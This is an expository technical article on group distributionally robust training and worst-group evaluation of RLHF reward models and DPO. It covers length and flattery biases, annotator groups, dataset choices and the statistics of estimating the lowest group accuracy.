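# Worst-Group and Distributionally Robust Training of Reward Models

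## What a reward model learns, and what its average accuracy hides

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the responses people prefer get higher scores, then use those scores to train a language model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues adapted it to instruction-following language models in 2022.

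Some tasks need no reward model, because a program can check a math answer or run unit tests on code. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture what people want from a response. In those cases, a learned score is still the main option.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$ and two responses, one that an annotator marked as chosen ($y^+$) and one marked as rejected ($y^-$). The model usually starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The only change to its structure is an extra linear layer at the end, which outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*).

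Annotators supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is the negative log of that probability:

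$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, with real scores from one reward model. A short, correct response says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. A longer response wrongly says that it illustrates entanglement, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. With the correct response as the chosen one, the score difference is −0.18, the modelled probability of the right choice is 0.455, and the loss is 0.787. The loss would be 0.693 if the scores were tied, and only 0.049 if the correct response led by 3 points.

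The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes a pair's two scores apart. The strength of the push equals one minus the modelled probability of the annotator's choice, which is 0.545 for the cat pair and 0.047 for a pair with a 3-point lead. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Average-loss training, the ordinary method, minimizes the mean loss over all pairs, so a large group's pushes can easily outweigh a small group's.

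### From scores to a language model

The language model that developers train against the score is the policy, written $\pi$. It learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Reward models have other uses too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, list the filtering of training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

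Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The maximization above has an exact solution. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's probability of the same response. Solving backwards for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \rho(x,y)$$

The term $c(x)$ contains a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. But $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. This leaves the Bradley-Terry loss with log-probability ratios in place of the scores, and we can train the language model on it directly. The reward is now implicit in the policy, but it is still learned by minimizing a mean loss over pairs, so anything underweighted by averaging in a reward model can also be underweighted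 in DPO.

The implicit reward can also rank held-out responses. On four preference datasets, Liu, Yao and colleagues found that DPO models ranked them 2 to 5 percentage points more accurately than ordinary reward models trained on the same data.

### What the average hides

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, and random guessing gets 50%. The size of the difference between the two scores doesn't matter, so the cat pair counts the same as any other error.

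Suppose a reward model reaches 80% accuracy on nine tenths of the pairs and 45% on the remaining tenth. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 45 = 76.5%, which looks respectable even though the model does worse than random guessing on the smaller group. The average can also hide a further decline in that group. If a new training run gains one point on the large group and loses nine on the small one, the average stays the same.

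RM-Bench shows the same thing in real models. It includes each correct and each incorrect response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one. In the "Easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the "Hard" ones the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The table gives accuracies in percent for four models. The first two rows come from the original benchmark. The third is for a model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained for *Patterning in Practice*, before any attempt to remove its biases, and the fourth comes from Skywork-Reward-V2.

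| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

The first model had the best average of the nearly 40 in the 2024 evaluation but fell below chance on the Hard comparisons. SOLAR ranked fourteenth on average, yet its lowest split score, 57.5%, was higher than the lowest split score of any other model in the published top twenty. That score was, unexpectedly, on the Easy split.

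The last row shows that high accuracy on Hard does not always require a new loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used only the Bradley-Terry loss, on 26 million carefully curated pairs, and a variant with additional relabelled pairs reached 93.5%. Six other models in the series, which were smaller or built on different base models, scored between 54.8% and 70.1%, so curation was not enough for every model.

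### Three kinds of failing group

A group here is a subset of preference pairs. Pairs are commonly grouped by who labelled them, what the prompt is about, or whether the label goes against a known bias.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of disagreement between annotator populations. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss," one reply draws on the user's faith and the other is secular, and two user bases choose differently. A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot match both groups' preferences. If nine in ten annotators choose the secular reply, the mean loss is lowest when that reply scores ln 9 (about 2.2 points) higher, and accuracy among the other tenth is then zero. Such disagreement is common. The paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide differences in preferred values within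 every country.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small DPO-trained model. When the results were split by annotators' level of education, the gap in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred responses tended to be below average for under-represented groups. Having too little data from these groups may not be the cause, or may be only part of it. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting individual annotators' judgments were more accurate for people who agreed more with others. The number of labels a person had supplied had no significant positive association with accuracy. This finding is a correlation, and it doesn't come from reward models.

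A reward model can fail on a prompt domain even when people agree on which response is better. For example, a question might end with the instruction "Answer without the letter u", where the chosen response obeys and the rejected one contains a u. RewardBench 2 tests such prompts with one correct response against three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The leading model averaged 84.1% over six domains and scored 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

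The cat pair is a bias-conflicting pair because the better response is shorter and the bias favors length. Such a bias can grow from a weak cue. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the longer response was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open datasets, and reward models turned that mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

Reward models can also learn to use flattery as a cue. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in training pairs so that it usually accompanied the correct answer, then weakened the link in a series of test sets. A small ordinary reward model fell to 47% accuracy on the worst of these sets, and to 31% in a second experiment with a different planted cue, compared with 49% for random scores in both experiments.

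### Why a small failing group matters to the policy

A held-out test set contains each kind of comparison in a fixed proportion, but these proportions can shift during policy training because the policy generates its own responses and moves toward whatever scores well. If longer responses score well, the policy's responses get longer, and more of the comparisons that matter are between a long wrong response and a short right one. In the earlier example, if the share of such comparisons grew from 10% to 50%, average accuracy would fall from 76.5% to 62.5% even though the reward model had not changed.

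In a prompt domain where the reward model is inaccurate, the policy optimizes a score that is close to noise. Where annotators disagree, a policy that maximizes the score will tend to give the majority's reply nearly every time, even if 10% of annotators prefer a different one.

Direct evidence is limited. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. Policies trained on reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat had ratings that depended less on style. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). These results fit the argument, but four reward models are too few to provide strong evidence.

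### Minimizing a maximum

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses the shifting proportions directly. Developers first specify an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of data distributions that the model might face. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ whose loss is lowest under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x, y^+, y^-)\big]$$

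If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is average-loss training again. Everything else depends on what goes into the set.

Group DRO's uncertainty set contains all mixtures of some given groups. The model must do well whether the bias-conflicting pairs make up a tenth of the data or all of it. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest one, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the objective reduces to the largest group loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts weight toward high-loss groups during training.

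The alternative is to build the set around individual pairs. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. With a distance of 0.1 in total variation, the maximization can move a tenth of the total weight from the easiest pairs to the hardest. This requires no group labels. But the hardest pairs may reflect a minority's view or an annotator's mistake, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) raise a related objection in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, that very general sets can optimize a model for distributions that will never occur. Defining the set by groups keeps it realistic, if someone knows beforehand which groups to name.

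### From robust optimization to preference learning

The general objective comes from robust optimization; Sagawa and colleagues trace it to Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) and Duchi and colleagues (2016). Hu and colleagues (2018) worked with mixtures of groups, as did Oren and colleagues (2019) in language modelling. Sagawa and colleagues then applied group DRO to large neural classifiers. In their best-known example, a model trained the ordinary way to recognize hair color in photographs of faces reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

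Researchers began applying the idea to preference learning in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used a group method on the policy, with groups that the algorithm inferred during training. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (May 2024), Ramesh, Hu and colleagues modified DPO to minimize the largest group loss. Within months, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced a robust DPO over individual pairs. Mandal and colleagues developed robust methods for both reward models and DPO in 2025, and *TPO* (2026) nests uncertainty about prompts and labels inside each group.

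The abbreviation GRPO causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Ramesh and colleagues use it for their method, group robust preference optimization. Far more papers use it for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of responses sampled for one prompt and scored against each other. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds group DRO to a "GRPO" baseline that is group relative policy optimization and has no worst-group objective of its own.

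## Choosing the groups

Group DRO guards a reward model against changes in the mix of the groups that developers have named. If no group isolates a certain kind of failure, the largest group loss can look fine while that failure persists. Developers can choose the groups in six steps:

1. Name the shift or harm to guard against. "The policy will drift toward long answers" is specific enough to act on, while "the model may be unfair" is not.
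2. List attributes that would separate the affected pairs from the rest, such as the length difference between the responses, the annotator's country or the topic.
3. Cross the attributes, so that each combination of values forms a cell.
4. Count the pairs in each cell, separately for the training data and the held-out data.
5. Merge cells that are too small, along the attribute that matters least to the harm in step 1.
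6. Train a model on the average loss, compare its errors across the cells, and merge those that behave alike.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their group-robust method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and similarly difficult. In their experiment with opinion data from five countries, two groups were already behind before preference training began, which left room for the method to help. If a group is behind because its labels are noisy, giving it extra weight may not help.

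### Groups of annotators

Partitioning the data by annotator requires recording who supplied each label, or at least that person's country or demographic group. The finest such partition makes each annotator a separate group.

Demographic groups do not necessarily differ in their preferences, though people often assume they do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two actions in written scenarios. Their tendency to pick actions that showed a given trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups. Splitting such data by demographics would give groups with much the same labels.

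Income, political party and age look more promising. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions implied by seven reward models' scores with survey answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States, and ranked the groups for each model by how closely their answers matched its scores. The rankings were very similar across models for income groups (a mean correlation of 0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but not for ethnicity (0.30) or citizenship (0.05). If several reward models' scores match the same income groups poorly, a new model's scores may well do so too. The study measured agreement with survey answers, not preference accuracy, so these attributes are candidates for step 2 and still need the check in step 6.

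Groups may also differ in what they ask about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 participants write their own prompts. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. A gap in accuracy between countries could therefore come from a difference in topics. Comparing people on nearly identical prompts avoids this problem. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was held fixed. Differences in language can cause the same problem, so *PALMs* (2026) translated all non-English pairs into English before comparing countries.

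Real differences can also disappear because the candidate responses are too alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. In 60 to 80% of cases, the set had no response that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized economic and physical security. Religious and secular annotators have little to disagree about if both responses in a pair are secular. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned toward a particular value beat their originals in about half of comparisons when trained on ordinary candidates, and in 70 to 90% when trained on the diverse ones. An AI judge both labelled the training data and scored the results.

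### Datasets that record who chose

The table shows what four public datasets record about the people behind their labels.

| Dataset | People | What they judged | Overlap between people | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | Responses to their own prompts, scored from 1 to 100 | One person per prompt | Country, demographics, topic |
| DICES-350 | 104 raters in the United States | The safety of single conversations | Every rater judged all 350 | Age, gender, ethnicity |
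| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents, with no individual records | Multiple-choice opinion questions | Several countries per question | Country |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | The best of four responses | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | Country, demographics, individuals |

PRISM's scores have to be converted into pairs. Four responses scored 80, 62, 62 and 30, for example, give five pairs and a tie. Participants compared different models only in the opening turn. In later turns they compared two responses from the same model, whose scores differed less. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census data. It is still used partly because, as *PRISM-X* (2026) notes, few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. But the median participant supplied only 19 comparisons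 in PRISM and 67 in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, so it is hard to treat each person as a group in either dataset.

DICES has no preference pairs, but it can help developers decide which groups to recruit. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every rater judge the same conversations, so differences in topic cannot explain disagreement between groups. They planned for 120 raters spread evenly over twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. After they removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, 49 Gen Z raters remained but only 28 millennials and 27 older people.

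GlobalOpinionQA gives the share of each country's respondents who picked each answer. To turn these shares into pairs, Ramesh and colleagues marked a country's most popular answer as chosen and a random other answer as rejected. The number of items ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. This method treats each country as unanimous, even if its most popular answer led only narrowly.

Many other datasets cannot be partitioned by annotator. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for example, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, but the release does not link comparisons to individuals. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that most developers disclose little about how they recruit or train annotators. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores but now includes the individual annotations.

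### Prompt domains and data sources

Domain labels are easier to get. Many datasets record where each pair came from, and a classifier or clustering algorithm can assign topics to the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suggest separating helpful from harmful prompts, or grouping by subject, such as math, physics and chemistry. Domain groups usually have no prompts in common, so their preference labels seldom contradict each other, whereas groups of annotators can see the same prompt and choose different responses.

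Data sources are convenient groups, but they may differ in their prompts, annotators, labelling instructions and the models that wrote the responses. Any of these differences could explain low accuracy on one source. Automatic topic clustering can leave some prompts without a group. Kirk and colleagues' clustering assigned 70% of PRISM's opening prompts to 22 topics and left 30% unassigned. Developers should keep unassigned prompts as a separate group, since dropping them would remove them from the uncertainty set.

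### Bias groups for pairs

The standard method in classification is to define a group for each combination of the correct label and a misleading attribute. In one task, Sagawa and colleagues trained models to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models learn to associate negation with contradiction, so the researchers split each of the three labels by whether the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which gave six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

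The recipe needs a change for preference pairs. Suppose the label is which response is better and the attribute is which response is longer. Crossing them gives four cells. Swapping the two responses moves a pair to another cell without changing the preference. For example, a pair whose first response was longer and better becomes one whose second response is longer and better. The four cells are therefore two groups, each counted twice: pairs in which the annotator chose the longer response and pairs in which they chose the shorter one.

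A definition that does not depend on the order uses the difference in the attribute between the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\Delta = a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-)$$

Here $a$ is the attribute, such as length in words. If the model is biased toward high values of $a$, the bias-conflicting pairs are those with $\Delta < 0$. Pairs with $\Delta$ close to zero can go into a third, neutral group, because a difference of 5 words between two 400-word responses hardly tests for length bias. For a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a response contains a flattering phrase, $\Delta$ is 1, 0 or −1.

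An attribute of the prompt alone always gives $\Delta = 0$. If a reward model adds two points to every response to a cooking prompt, the ranking of those responses doesn't change. The topic matters only if it changes how the model scores responses relative to each other, for example if it favors long answers in chat and short ones in safety. This is a reason to define groups by combining domain with a response attribute, such as length.

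A program can measure length or count Markdown symbols, but detecting flattery may take a classifier, whose mistakes put pairs in the wrong group. Annotators also sometimes have good reason to prefer an attribute that is easy to mistake for pure bias. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to stay within 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings, yet participants still gave slightly longer responses higher scores. Some of those responses may have been more informative. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

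### An example with length and domain

The table below uses invented numbers for 40,000 training pairs. Lengths count as similar if they differ by less than 10%. Each cell gives the number of pairs, followed by the accuracy on new pairs of the same kind for a model trained on the average loss.

| Domain | Longer response chosen | Similar length | Shorter response chosen | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
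| Chat | 13,200 (86%) | 3,600 (66%) | 7,200 (58%) | 24,000 (74.6%) |
| Code | 4,000 (80%) | 1,600 (68%) | 2,400 (70%) | 8,000 (74.6%) |
| Math | 3,000 (76%) | 1,500 (70%) | 1,500 (74%) | 6,000 (74.0%) |
| Safety | 600 (52%) | 150 (70%) | 1,250 (90%) | 2,000 (77.1%) |
| All domains | 20,800 (82.4%) | 6,850 (67.4%) | 12,350 (65.5%) | 40,000 (74.6%) |

Grouping by domain alone reveals no problem. All four domains score between 74% and 78%, and safety scores highest. Grouping by length alone exposes a length bias, but it places the weakest cell inside the group with the highest accuracy.

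The 600 safety pairs in which annotators chose the longer response form one cell. In most safety pairs the better response is a short refusal, and the model has learned to favor those, so it fails on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, where the full answer should beat the refusal. The pairs in this cell fit the general bias toward longer responses but conflict with the pattern in the safety domain, where shorter responses are usually better.

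Some of the twelve cells can now merge. A held-out set one tenth the size would contain only 15 safety pairs of similar length, so each would change the measured accuracy by almost 7 points. Pairs of similar length provide little information about length bias in any domain, so all four of those cells can form one group of 6,850. The two remaining math cells differ by only 2 points and can also merge, leaving eight groups. The 600 safety pairs stay separate despite their small number because they are the ones that need protection. Collecting more of them would be worthwhile.

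### How finely to divide the data

Coarse groups can hide a failure, as in the example, while fine ones leave too few pairs to learn from. Theory gives a rough idea of how error grows as the smallest group shrinks. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under a limit on how much outcomes may differ between groups. Its guarantee includes a sampling error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving that error takes four times as many examples in that group. The bound in *TPO* on how far the learned parameters are from the best ones shrinks only as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Both are upper limits and real errors may be much smaller, but in both the smallest group sets the limit, however large the full dataset is.

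Intersectional groups, which combine several personal attributes, get small quickly as attributes are added. Choi and colleagues give "married Asian woman" as an example. Community Alignment has 2,215 annotators in its demographically balanced subsets. Crossing five countries with two genders and three age bands makes 30 cells with about 74 people each. Adding four ethnic categories makes 120 cells with about 18 people each. At 67 comparisons per person, a cell of 18 has over 1,200 comparisons, but they reflect the tastes of only 18 people. The number of annotators is therefore a better guide than the number of comparisons to whether a cell represents a population.

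Choi and colleagues reduce computation by comparing each group with one reference group. For 30 groups, this takes 29 comparisons instead of 435. The method does not address the shortage of data.

### Whether the model sees the group

Whether the model should see the group label depends on the kind of group. Sagawa and colleagues use group labels only during training and never give them to the model as input. Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt as text, so one model can learn different preferences for, say, Nigeria and Japan.

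When the groups are made up of annotators, the extra input text lets a reward model score a religious reply higher for one user base and a secular reply higher for another. But the deployed system then has to know or guess the user's group. Adding the text only at deployment is unlikely to be enough, since Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer existing reward models away from their social biases. Designers must also decide which attributes should affect the answer. Choi and colleagues suggest that an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender. They consider using recorded attributes, attributes that a language model infers from the prompt, or no attributes at all.

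The model can usually infer a prompt's domain from the prompt itself. But when groups are defined by a bias, the model must not see the group label, because the label reveals which response the annotator preferred. If the input states that the annotator chose the shorter response, the model can reach perfect accuracy by scoring shorter responses higher, without learning anything about quality.

### Groups that miss the true cause

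Developers will often pick an attribute that is related to the real cause of a failure but is not the cause itself. Sagawa and colleagues tested such a choice with their hair-color classifier, which made mistakes because hair color was correlated with gender in the training photographs. To define the groups, they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Crossing all five with hair color gave 64 groups.

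Group DRO on these 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for average-loss training. The imperfect groups preserved about 84% of the gain. This is encouraging for anyone unsure which attributes matter, but lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and the test covered only one image dataset. A weaker stand-in could preserve much less of the gain.

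A result on preference pairs is less encouraging. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang clustered preference data into six groups by the similarity of prompts and responses, then changed the groups' proportions at test time. Compared with ordinary DPO, the version of their method that only reweights groups raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% on one small model and left it at 83.4% on another. The first model's worst group was more than 5 points below average, so the groups did differ in error. The clusters may not have matched the cause of the errors, or reweighting may have been unable to fix them.

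### Groups that change from within

Even with the right groups, the kinds of pairs within a group can differ between training and deployment, and group DRO does not guard against this. The 600 safety pairs in the example might all concern computing, while users of the deployed system ask about medicines.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) measured how such a change can affect image classifiers. In one test, none of the blond men in the training photographs wore glasses, but all of those in the test photographs did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. In another test, the researchers changed the species of bird in the smallest group, and accuracy was only about 2 points lower than on the original data with corrected labels.

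Their remedy adds a second level to the uncertainty set. The outer level still covers all mixtures of groups, and the inner level lets each group's distribution move by a limited distance:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g} \Big\}$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one, $P_g$ is the group's training distribution, and $n_g$ is its number of examples. The distance $W_\infty$ is the furthest that any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other, measured in the network's internal features. Examples in a group of 100 are allowed to move ten times as far as those in a group of 10,000, since a small sample is less likely to represent its group well. At each training step, the algorithm shifts an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit. It then updates the group weights and the model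 using the altered example.

This raised worst-group accuracy in the glasses test from 59.8% to 72.1%, still far below the 90.4% that the same method reached on the original data. The gain in the bird test was 2 points. Jo and colleagues worked only with images and left text for future work.

*TPO* applies a similar idea to DPO. It alters the numerical representation of each prompt and allows for some flipped preference labels. On the smaller of the two models, altering the representations without reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy under the changed proportions from 76.2% to 80.4%, and the full method reached 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from protection against changes within groups, although the test used DPO rather than a separate reward model.

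## Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably

Once the groups are fixed, evaluators can compute worst-group accuracy by scoring the reward model on held-out pairs from each group and reporting the lowest result. Each result is noisy because it comes from a limited sample, and picking the lowest adds further error, which grows with the number of groups.

### Sampling error in one group

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, and the test set has $n$ independent pairs from that group. The standard error of the measured accuracy, roughly its typical distance from $p$, is

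$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model ranks 70% of a group's 100 pairs correctly, the standard error is 4.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way. The standard error formula fails for tiny groups. If a model ranks all 15 pairs in a group correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 80% to 100%.

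Test pairs are often not fully independent, because a reward model tends to get comparisons from the same person or prompt right or wrong together. If each person supplies $m$ of the $n$ comparisons and the outcomes for each person have a correlation of $\rho$, the accuracy estimate is only as precise as one from $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent comparisons. For the earlier cell of 18 Community Alignment annotators with 67 comparisons each, a correlation of just 0.05 would make the 1,206 comparisons equivalent to about 280 independent ones. Anyone who estimates the error by resampling should therefore resample people or prompts, keeping all the comparisons from each one together.

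### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose ten groups each have a true accuracy of 70% and 100 test pairs. By chance, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 63% on average. The table gives normal approximations of the expected lowest measured accuracy, in percent, for other cases in which every group's true accuracy is 70%.

| Pairs per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
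| 50 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 56.8 |
| 100 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| 400 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| 1,600 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 67.7 |

The lowest measured group accuracy is always biased downward as an estimate of the true worst-group accuracy. It can't exceed the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, which is correct on average.

The bias nearly disappears when one group is clearly worse than the rest. If one group's true accuracy is 60% and the other nine are at 75%, the expected minimum is within 0.3 points of 60%. The bias is largest when the groups are equal, which can distort comparisons between training methods. Suppose robust training brings all ten groups to 70%. True worst-group accuracy has risen by 10 points, but the expected measured gain is only about 3, from 60% to 63%.

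Sampling noise also inflates the measured gaps between groups. With ten groups of 100 pairs and equal true accuracy, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 14 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several common measures of disparity are biased upward for this reason. They give an exact correction for the variance of the group accuracies, which is to subtract the average squared standard error. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds a second round of sampling noise, so its intervals often miss the true disparity. Their corrected estimator subtracts that noise too. On a standard income-prediction dataset, apparently significant disparities became insignificant after this correction.

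### Telling two models apart

To compare two models on separate samples from one group, the number of pairs needed for each model is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing an accuracy of 67.5% from one of 72.5% takes about 1,300 pairs per group, while distinguishing 69% from 71% takes about 8,200.

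Testing both models on the same pairs needs fewer. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. If $d$ is the share of pairs that only one model ranks correctly and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the requirement becomes

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the better model alone is right on 10% of pairs, and the other alone is right on 5%. Then $d$ is 0.15, $\delta$ is 0.05, and about 460 pairs are enough. The saving is largest for models that make similar errors, as two versions of one reward model probably will. A paired test needs each model's result on every item, which a leaderboard average doesn't provide. Stanford's AIMS Lab has released such results for RewardBench 2, covering 1,824 items and 188 test subjects.

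These sample sizes apply only if the group was chosen before anyone saw the scores. Two models may also have different worst groups, in which case their worst-group accuracies are measured on different sets of pairs.

### Better estimates of the minimum

**Simultaneous confidence intervals** are the most direct remedy. The simplest version divides the allowed 5% error rate among the groups. For ten groups of 100 pairs, with 70% accuracy in each, this widens each interval from about ±9 to ±13 percentage points. All ten intervals then contain their groups' true accuracies at least about 95% of the time, and whenever they do, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

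In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a bootstrap method that also works for large collections of overlapping groups. They resample the held-out data many times, scale each group's deviation so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest scaled deviation in each resample. They then use the 95th percentile of these maximums to set each group's margin, in proportion to that group's scaling. This accounts for the errors that overlapping groups share, though the guarantee is exact only in large samples.

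They also offer a less strict method for flagging weak groups. In an audit of the COMPAS criminal-risk scores, they tested 58 combinations of race, gender and age and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. For a reward model, this method suits a search for groups that need more data, while the simultaneous intervals are better for supporting a claim that no group's accuracy falls below some level.

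**Splitting the test data** removes the downward bias of the ordinary minimum. The evaluator finds the worst group on one half and reports that group's accuracy on the other half. With ten equal groups at 70%, the reported accuracy is 70% on average. If the evaluator picks the wrong group, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. The ordinary minimum errs in the opposite direction, so reporting both is informative.

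**Shrinkage** pulls noisy group scores toward the overall average. One version, called empirical Bayes, estimates a group's accuracy as

$$\hat\mu_g = \hat\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_g^2}\,(z_g-\hat\mu)$$

Here $z_g$ is the group's measured accuracy, $\hat\mu$ is the average over groups, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. Suppose the average is 72%, $\tau$ is 5 points, and a group's measured accuracy is 52%. Its estimate is about 67% with 25 pairs and about 55% with 400.

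*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses information from related groups to help estimate each group's performance. Its regression has a term for each attribute and one for each combination, with a penalty that shrinks terms the data don't support. The researchers tested it on hospital records, using samples of 5,000 patients in 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 patients. The regression and simple shrinkage were both much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

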